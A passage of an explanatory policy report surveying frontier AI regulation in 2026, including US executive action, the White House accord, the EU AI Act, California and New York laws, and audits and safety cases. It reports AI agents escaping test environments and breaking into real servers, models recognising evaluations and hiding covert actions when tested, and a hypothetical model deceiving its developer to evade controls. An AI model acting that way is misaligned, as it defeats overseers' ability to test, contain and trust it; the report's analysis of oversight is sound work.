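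1. Federal agencies develop a classified set of tests, or benchmarks, for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and choose a threshold.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model passes the threshold and so counts as a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
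4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who use the model to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure before it spreads further.

The order rules out reading any of this as authority to require licensing or preclearance. It also covers only the danger from hacking, so a model that could help somebody make a pathogen would fall below the threshold if it was poor at hacking.

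Worries about competitiveness shaped the time limit. The White House called off a signing ceremony planned for 21 May because officials feared that the original order would hold American companies back, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. That draft would have given the government up to 90 days. Some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) by the lobbying firm BGR. Thirty days may be enough to run prepared tests and warn the owners of vulnerable software, but it leaves little time to investigate a surprising result. A developer can also leave the process at any time.

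In *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray calls the order "voluntary in form" but notes that it creates lasting institutions, including the NSA's benchmarks. A later Congress could make the same tests compulsory without having to invent them, which worries opponents of licensing and encourages its supporters.

### The framework nobody could read

The agencies had 60 days to design the details. On 4 August they presented a framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. The companies agreed to it, and the White House kept it secret. Nolan learned some of its contents from people familiar with the process. It reportedly covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities that present a "national-security risk", though one of those people said the framework doesn't clearly define either term. Companies should submit a model when it is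 almost ready for launch. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs all access, and even the developer's staff may face limits on using it.

That last condition would address a gap, because a company can use a powerful model internally for months before the public hears of it. Excluding open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, leaves another gap. The exclusion covers the Chinese models that most worry US officials, and Nolan found that American companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit their models.

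Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that favours enforceable rules, organised the broadest objection. In September ARI (2026) and 27 other organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. The signatories ranged from the Center for American Progress, on the left, to Americans for Prosperity, a free-market group. They accepted that national security might justify withholding some portions, but argued that the government must disclose the standards, requirements and structure of the reviews, and that Congress needs to see the framework to write a law on the same subject. Representative Lori Trahan, who sponsors a rival plan, wants a civilian agency to conduct the reviews so that people can question it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a signatory of the letter, objects instead because he thinks secret reviews amount to licensing in practice.

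These complaints are strong because the secrecy goes well beyond the test questions. The government can reasonably keep those hidden, but developers and the public still need to know which models must be tested and what happens to those that fail. Outsiders currently have little way of telling how many models the government has reviewed, or whether any review has changed a release.

### The White House accord

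The reviews cover what a model can do. After the summer's break-ins, pressure grew to address how companies control their models. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI. Mark Zuckerberg signed for Meta, Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Elon Musk for xAI, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Jensen Huang for the chip designer Nvidia. Zuckerberg circulated the draft and Huang gathered support for it, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). The heads of Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch where the others agreed the text, but neither company signed.

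The accord's text, much of which appears in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), calls for four layers of control in each company:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and must ensure that models do not hack into systems.
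2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The second and fourth layers address a weakness that the break-ins exposed, when OpenAI's staff missed chances to intervene. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives had also dismissed internal safety warnings months earlier. A team assigned to follow up such warnings, and a committee that hears about them from someone other than the chief executive, could make the warnings harder to ignore.

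The accord's most obvious omission is penalties. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it, and Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories wrote that it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time".

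Other gaps matter as much. The auditor judges whether a company's controls operate "as intended", but the company decides what is intended, so weak controls could pass. The terms that webindia123 reports do not require a company to publish an audit, tell the government about a bad one, or delay a model that fails. They also do not limit how fast companies develop their models, so Gan's model predicts that audits alone would not slow the race.

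Trump told reporters that the competing companies were "really going to be policing each other," according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. But the audit reports go to a company's own board, so rivals would have little information to act on unless the companies agreed to share more. They could do so at the regular meetings they promised to hold to update their standards.

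The accord had no timetable until 3 December, when the signatories met the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump had set up to work out policy on frontier AI. SpaceX, which owns xAI, took its place at the table. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed:

| Deadline | What each company undertakes to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an internal safety team, engage an outside auditor, and announce a plan and schedule for technical controls |
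| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to convene the board committee that reviews compliance |

These dates make the accord easier to check, since a company either has an auditor on 1 January or doesn't. But none of them is a deadline for the auditor to finish, and the auditor may start work a month before there are any minimum standards to audit against. The companies will only "aim" to hold the board meeting, according to the White House wording in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

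Governments outside the United States have also struggled to get firm promises. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the agreement contains no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

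### Speed against cost

Supporters of voluntary rules argue that law can't keep up with AI, and the recent record gives them some support. Zuckerberg had the idea for the accord at a state dinner, and Trump signed it the following week. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, but its duties for general-purpose models began to apply only in August 2025. A law based on the principles in an earlier report by a House task force on AI would now need amending. Duball writes that House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological change had "rendered obsolete" those principles.

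The accord was signed quickly, but it had no deadlines for the first nine weeks. By the end of January 2027, four months after the signing, a company could have met every deadline without completing an audit. The flexibility of voluntary commitments also lets companies weaken them. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a promise to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. The company argued that stopping alone would achieve little while its competitors carried on. That may be correct, but it means the promise lapsed in the circumstances it was made for.

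In a second example, OpenAI promised in 2023 to devote 20% of the computing power it had then secured to research on controlling superintelligent AI. Fortune reported in 2024 that the research team never received anything close to that amount, and OpenAI disbanded the team within a year of announcing it. Computing power is a frontier developer's scarcest resource, so this was among the most expensive promises a company could have made. The low scores for protecting weights in the study by Wang and colleagues are also consistent with a pattern of companies falling short on expensive commitments, because strong security is expensive and slows researchers down, although secrecy could explain part of the result.

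Companies sometimes take costly precautions that the law does not require. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could repair flaws before attackers found them, and OpenAI delayed the release of Astra after the Hugging Face incident. In both cases the danger was easy to see and the public was watching. Voluntary restraint is harder when a precaution costs money every month and the harm it prevents is one nobody has seen yet.

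Voluntary commitments have a longer record in older industries. After a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, American chemical companies adopted a voluntary programme called Responsible Care. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that members were reducing their pollution more slowly than non-members. The programme had no outside inspection and no real penalty at the time, so a company could join for its reputation and change little.

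American nuclear operators did better. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they founded an institute that inspects every plant and shares its ratings with the heads of the other companies. Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), credits it with large improvements in safety. The operators knew that another accident anywhere might shut them all down, which is similar to the shared interest that Trump described. But they could also see one another's results, and the institute was backed by a federal regulator that could shut a plant.

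AI companies have the shared interest, and they should have auditors from January, but it is undecided whether a regulator will back them. In October the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force warned companies that delayed notification and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", and they plan a system for developers to report breaches and other incidents. But the force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The force has until about mid-February 2027 to decide how the government should handle the technology.

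## What do binding laws already require of frontier developers?

Frontier developers already have legal duties outside US federal law. The European Union, California and South Korea regulate the models that take the most computation to train, and New York will do so from January 2027. China controls which AI services may be offered to its public. The EU and US state laws require developers to write down how they will manage severe risks, show this plan to a regulator or the public, and report serious incidents. Developers that don't comply risk a fine. None of these governments requires developers to get permission before training a model.

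### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, has one set of rules for particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, and another for "general-purpose AI models", which companies build into many different products. The rules for models matter most to frontier developers, and they apply to any company that puts such a model on the European market, even if it has no office in Europe. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the text as it has stood since July.

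Every provider of a general-purpose model must adopt a policy for obeying copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Most must also keep technical documentation, including test results, and tell the businesses that build on the model what it can and cannot do. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from these documentation duties, unless the model has "systemic risk". Providers of models with systemic risk have four further duties:

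1. Evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave.
2. Assess and reduce systemic risks to the Union, including risks that stem from the model's development.
3. Report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.
4. Protect the model and the computers that hold it against theft and attack.

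The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing this threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model is exceptionally safe for its size, and the Commission may add a smaller model to the list if its abilities warrant it. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law, unless the European Parliament or the member states object within three months. This flexibility partly makes up for the weakness of a fixed compute threshold, which becomes a poorer guide to a model's abilities as algorithms improve.

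The requirement to "assess and reduce systemic risks" is vague, so the AI Office had independent experts draft a Code of Practice, which it published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories must always consider four dangers: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each company decides in advance how much risk it will accept, tests the model against that standard, and sends the AI Office a report that justifies the release. The code also defines "undue delay" in reporting incidents. A first report is due within two days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm.

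A company that doesn't sign the code must still obey the Act and show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Signatories can still be fined, because the code does not create a legal presumption that they comply.

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market before the duties began into line. The Commission can now go through the following steps, though it need not take all of them:

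1. It talks to the developer. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls these compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice".
2. It requests documents and information, and can fine a developer that answers falsely or not at all.
3. It evaluates the model itself, or appoints outside experts to do so, and may ask for access to the source code.
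4. It can require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict sales of the model or withdraw it from the European market.
5. It can fine a developer that broke the rules intentionally or negligently up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The developer can answer the European Commission's preliminary findings before any fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the amount. The Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), which sets out the detailed procedure, came into force only on 10 August 2026.

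### What the digital omnibus changed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the Act through a "digital omnibus", a package that amends several digital laws together. Industry had complained about the burden, and the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late. For AI, the proposal led to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the original duties would have begun.

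| Rule | Earlier start date | Start date now |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale in August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
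| Ban on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The omnibus postponed protections for job applicants and borrowers but did not delay frontier developers' duties. It put the AI Office, rather than national authorities, in charge of supervising most AI systems, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own model. It also removed the Commission's power to give a code of practice "general validity" across the Union, so a company such as Meta can continue to decline the code and comply in its own way.

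### California and New York

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that the final law is narrower than earlier proposals, which would have required third-party audits and a "kill switch" for some AI. Anthropic supported the bill, according to an analysis for the California Assembly, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which represent technology companies, opposed it.

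California's *SB 53* applies to anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, secure their models' weights and manage the dangers of using their models internally. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model, summarising their risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement.

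The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, which makes the voluntary promise made in Seoul a legal duty for them. The law sets no safety standard of its own. Each company writes its framework and can weaken it. A company could drop a promise to pause training without anyone's consent, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

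Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident creates an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence* explains that the law also bars developers from silencing covered employees who reasonably believe that the company is endangering the public or violating the act. The Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. For a company that earns $10 billion a year, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.01% of revenue, so the embarrassment of a public lawsuit may deter it more than the fine.

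New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with the usual 15 days in California. It creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee these developers, and sets maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and its maximum fines were $10 million and $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's SB 53, and the revised law dropped the prohibition.

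### One developer under two laws

Suppose Larkfield, an imaginary San Francisco company with $10 billion in annual revenue, wants to train a model with 2 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens and sell it worldwide. Multiplying the parameters by the tokens and then by six gives 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above both thresholds.

Larkfield's duties begin before the model exists. Its engineers can calculate the total compute when they plan the training run, so the two weeks for notifying the European Commission start then, rather than when training passes 10²⁵ FLOP about 4% of the way through. In California, the company counts as a frontier developer as soon as it starts training with the intention of exceeding 10²⁶ operations, and it must have published its safety framework online by then.

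Before releasing the model, Larkfield uses it internally to write software. California requires the company to assess the catastrophic risk from that use and send the Office of Emergency Services a summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets. These summaries are confidential, according to a digest of the bill published by CalMatters. If Larkfield has signed the EU's code, it also gives the AI Office its safety framework.

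Suppose Larkfield's model breaks into a supplier's servers to get data for a task and copies some customer records. Larkfield may not have to report this to California, because nobody has died or been injured and the damage is far below $1 billion. The incident would count only if the model had deceived Larkfield to get round its controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. It would be similarly unclear whether several of the break-ins of summer 2026 had to be reported, because they were alarming mainly for what they suggested about future models. The EU's definition of a serious incident is wider. It includes serious harm to property and violations of laws that protect fundamental rights, which could cover the copied records. But the model isn't on the European market yet, so Larkfield's lawyers could argue that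 the Act's reporting duty has not begun.

Larkfield publishes its California transparency report on the day it releases the model. For Europe, it appoints a legal representative in the EU, completes its technical documentation, publishes the summary of its training data and sends the AI Office the code's safety report. Larkfield can use much of the same testing for both governments, which keeps the added expense down.

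Suppose Larkfield hid a failed safety test from both California and the European Commission. California could seek up to $1 million for each violation. The Commission could fine the company up to $300 million and order it to withdraw the model from the European market. The European law therefore gives Larkfield a much stronger reason to be honest, even though the company and its computers are in California.

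### Asia and the United Kingdom

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) compares the policies of seven countries and the EU as of mid-August 2026, and describes South Korea as combining support for industry with a comprehensive AI statute. This statute, the AI Basic Act, took effect on 22 January 2026. Its safety duties apply to models trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP that also meet other tests of sophistication and impact. Developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The penalties are tiny, with a maximum fine of 30 million won (about $20,000) for disobeying an order to correct conduct, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

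Japan's AI Promotion Act, which took full effect in September 2025, imposes no fines. Prabhakar and colleagues say it relies on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure. Companies are asked to cooperate with government policy, and officials can investigate serious misuse and publish their findings. This may have some influence on large Japanese companies, which are reluctant to defy a ministry, but a foreign developer with few Japanese customers has less to fear.

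China regulates services more than models. Its August 2023 rules apply to companies that offer generative AI services to the public in mainland China. A service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities before launch. Providers must prevent their services from producing illegal content, which includes political material that other countries would protect as free speech. Since September 2025 they have also had to label AI-generated content. China is stricter than the EU or any American state in one respect, because officials can block a chatbot before it reaches the public. However, the assessment focuses on content and data, so it is a poor test of whether a model might escape its developer's control.

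The United Kingdom has no general AI statute and relies on its existing regulators for fields such as medicine, finance and data protection. The government that took office in 2024 promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models. But the AI Security Institute (AISI) still depends on developers' cooperation to test models before release, and it cannot fine them or block a release.

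| Law | Who is covered | What they owe | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, with added duties above 10²⁵ FLOP | Documentation, testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and withdrawal from the market |
| California: SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, mainly those with over $500 million in revenue | Published framework and model reports, summaries of internal risk, incident reports in 15 days | Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
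| New York: RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Published framework, incident reports in 72 hours | Attorney General, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act | Developers of advanced models from 10²⁶ FLOP, and providers of high-impact or generative AI | Risk management over the model's life, and notice to users | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
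| Japan: AI Promotion Act | Companies that develop or use AI | Cooperation with government policy and inquiries | Central government | None |
| China: generative AI and labelling rules | Providers of generative AI to the public in mainland China | Security assessment and registration for influential services, control of content, labels | Cyberspace Administration and other ministries | Suspension of the service, and fines under cybersecurity and data laws |
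| UK: existing law | Companies in regulated fields, whether or not they use AI | Whatever the law for each field requires | Existing regulators | None specific to frontier AI |

### Enforcement so far

The Commission has not yet fined anyone under the rules for general-purpose models. But Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that within a month of gaining its enforcement powers, the Commission had sent developers of the most advanced models information requests about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, confirmed the requests but didn't say who had received them.

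Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls the summer's break-ins the first test of the Act. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen has said the requests cover, among other things, whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

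On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies.

Any case will face a serious legal objection, because the Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. This exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. An accidental escape hardly fits that definition, even though it reached real servers at Hugging Face.

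The Commission has a better argument about models already on sale. Their providers must assess risks that stem from development, so a badly contained test might be evidence that a company assessed those risks poorly. Stanciuc reports that officials may similarly treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The exemption also ends once a model is on the market, so it would not protect a careless test of a model that customers were already using. If the Commission loses, other developers will learn that the Act hardly covers the stage at which the worst incidents so far have occurred.

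The AI Office also has to find staff for such cases. Before its powers began, only 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by Pour Demain, a think tank, that at least 160 people should supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The office can call on a panel of 60 independent scientists, which met specially in October to discuss loss of control and recursive self-improvement, but part-time advisers can't do the daily work of an investigation.

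California's law received an early test in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that combined high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, but admitted that the wording was ambiguous. Because developers write their own frameworks, they can benefit from vague wording. For now, outsiders cannot tell how many incidents developers have reported, because the reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised totals each year, starting in 2027.

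### Which risks of superintelligence remain

The largest gap concerns AI that a company never sells. The EU's duties mostly begin when a developer puts a model on the market, and China's generative AI rules exempt services that the public can't use. But a developer that built a superintelligent system might keep it private, both to stop rivals from studying it and because the developer could earn more by using it for AI research than by selling access to it. Recursive self-improvement would also take place inside the company.

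Lawyers disagree about how far the European gap extends. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal commentary on a Chinese business site, argues that the Act's definitions leave unreleased models largely outside its reach. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume so. The Act's preamble partly supports Andrš. It excuses a model used for "purely internal processes" only if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A company that used a secret model to write most of the code for its commercial chatbot might fail that test. A company that used the model only to design the model's successor would have a stronger defence, at least until the successor went on sale.

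California's SB 53 goes furthest on loss of control, since it requires large developers to assess the risks of using their models internally, including the danger that a model will evade oversight. But the law only requires them to describe the danger and how they manage it. If a company reported in its quarterly summary that its model might soon be beyond anyone's control, the state's Office of Emergency Services would have no power under SB 53 to make the company stop.

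None of these laws limits how fast capabilities may grow, so they would leave in place the incentive to race that Gan describes. They also regulate each developer separately. If three companies each judged their own risk to be small, no regulator would have to assess whether their combined risk was acceptable.

Compute thresholds could miss dangerous models too. If the computation needed for a given level of performance keeps falling threefold a year, performance that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. A model trained with that much computation would be just above the EU's presumption threshold but far below California's threshold. The Commission could designate a model even if it fell below the EU threshold. In California, a state agency will review the definitions each year from 2027, but only the legislature can change them.

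The laws do even less about concentration of power. A company that used superintelligence to dominate the economy without killing anyone or damaging property would not create a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice agree to look for systemic risks beyond the four it specifies. Economic domination might be one, but the Code leaves much of that judgment to the signatories. The AI Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a government that built a superintelligence for its armed forces, or took one over from a company, could keep it outside the Act.

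The European Commission can order a developer to withdraw a dangerous model from the EU market. This is the EU's strongest power, but it would not stop the developer from running the same model in an American data centre.

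## Who checks what developers say about safety?

Most current laws depend on what developers tell officials. California lets large developers write their own safety frameworks and summarise their own risk assessments, and the EU's AI Office starts from the developer's own report. The developer knows far more about its model than anyone else, because it has the training records, the failed tests and the staff who ran them. It also gains from a favourable report, since a bad one could delay a release or send customers to a rival.

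Even an honest developer has only some of the information needed to judge safety. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer knows its model's weaknesses but not how customers will use it. Customers know the use but may never hear of the weaknesses, often because suppliers keep them confidential. Asking the model doesn't supply the missing information, because an AI agent will give a plausible explanation of what it did whether or not the explanation is true. The paper also argues that supervisors who only review past conduct can't manage the risks of autonomous systems, so some checks have to come earlier.

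Outsiders have five main ways to test a developer's account:

| Check | Information it produces | Who receives it | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government evaluation | What a model can do, and how well its safeguards hold | The developer, officials and sometimes the public | Repairs, or a delay if the developer agrees or a law requires it |
| Safety case | The developer's argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use | A regulator or the company's board | Acceptance, or a demand for better evidence |
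| External audit | Whether the developer keeps its promises, and sometimes whether they are good enough | The board, and in some proposals a regulator and the public | Corrections, lost business or a penalty |
| Incident report | What went wrong and why | A regulator, and ideally other developers | An investigation, and warnings to others |
| Whistleblower's disclosure | What the company knows but has not reported | A regulator, legislators or the press | An investigation, or retaliation if the law is weak |

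### Government tests and what they miss

The UK's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department, test models for dangerous abilities and try to get past their safeguards. Their staff can use secret information about weapons and hacking that a private tester would rarely see. In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have used the flaws to take over the session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day.

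CAISI couldn't have ordered that repair and didn't need to, because OpenAI wanted the flaws fixed as much as CAISI did. The arrangement would face a harder test if CAISI found that a valuable model was too dangerous to release.

Tests can also miss rare behaviour. Anthropic's review found that its models had broken into real systems in 6 of 141,006 runs. If a model misbehaved at that rate everywhere, an evaluator who did 1,000 runs would have about a 4% chance of seeing it at all, while customers who started a million runs a day would see it about 43 times daily. The true rate depends heavily on the task and the test environment, but a few hundred clean runs can't rule out a fault that appears once in 20,000. Testing for abilities has a similar limit. An evaluator can prove that a model can do something by getting it to do it, but if the evaluator fails, somebody with better tools or more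 patience may still succeed.

Checking safety is also difficult because models increasingly recognise tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Recognising a test also changes how models behave. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI found that models took fewer covert actions, such as hiding information from their users, when they reasoned that somebody was testing them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired, warned that dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed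 before release.

An AI model can learn in training to behave better when it recognizes a test, even if nobody intended it to. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this by design until 2015, using software that engineers had written to detect the official emissions test and clean up the exhaust while it lasted. Researchers exposed the cars by measuring their exhaust on ordinary roads. AI evaluators can likewise use tasks copied from real work and keep monitoring models after release. They can also suppress the internal signals that accompany a model's recognition of a test and see whether it behaves worse, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. But that requires access to the model's inner workings, which developers seldom give to outsiders.

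A model can also mistake a real situation for a test, as when Claude Opus 4.7 took a real company for part of an exercise. A model that behaves well only when it thinks the stakes are real is still dangerous if it often misjudges whether they are.

### Safety cases

No single test can establish that a system is safe, so some regulators ask for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to show that the platform is safe, because an inspector can find nothing wrong with a platform that is unsafe.

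*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments that an AI developer could make for the safety of its model. The developer could argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it if it tried, or that it would not try even if it could. The developer might also rely on the judgment of other AI systems that have earned trust. The first argument gets harder to make as models improve. The third is hard to prove about a model that can recognise a test, so developers of very capable models may depend heavily on controls.

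Suppose OpenAI had written a safety case for its hacking tests in the spring of 2026. It might have rested on three claims:

1. The models have no route to the internet.
2. If they find one, monitoring will reveal it.
3. Staff will then stop the test.

A reviewer could have asked for evidence of each claim, such as an attempt by experts to break out and a drill for the staff on call. Monitoring did raise an alert in June, but the first and third claims turned out to be false. The exercise also helps reviewers avoid underestimating the chance that all three barriers fail together. If each fails one time in ten, all three will fail together one time in a thousand only if the failures are unrelated, and a company in a hurry may neglect all its barriers at once.

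The report with which signatories of the EU's code justify a release is already close to a safety case.

### What an external audit involves

The value of an external audit depends on its terms. The companies that signed the White House accord have until 31 December to engage auditors, but they have published little about what those auditors will be allowed to see. The most detailed proposal is in the July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Trahan has since revised it, and it has not become law. The July text would require an annual audit of any frontier developer that had earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the previous three years.

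Under the bill, the developer must give the auditor all the records, systems and staff that the work reasonably requires. To protect its secrets, the developer may insist that the auditor work on its premises and may restrict note-taking. These limits make sense because an auditor's laptop would be an attractive target for thieves, but an auditor without notes may struggle to defend a critical finding later.

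The bill's annual audit is a compliance audit, which checks only whether a company followed its own safety framework, however undemanding. Judging whether the framework is good enough would require an adequacy assessment. The bill's auditor must, however, also examine whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have real power to carry it out.

Auditors also need a standard to judge against. The bill refers to "generally accepted" auditing approaches, but hardly any exist yet for frontier AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. The lowest is a short review with limited access, and the highest is continuous verification that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. With labels like these, the public would at least know how much to trust a clean audit.

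The bill lets the developer pay the auditor but forbids any fee that depends on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The developer could still hire a more lenient auditor the following year.

Finally, the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days, with a reason for each redaction. Without such a duty, publication depends on the company's goodwill. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI shared sensitive information in return for the right to approve METR's report before publication.

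### Auditors whom the client pays

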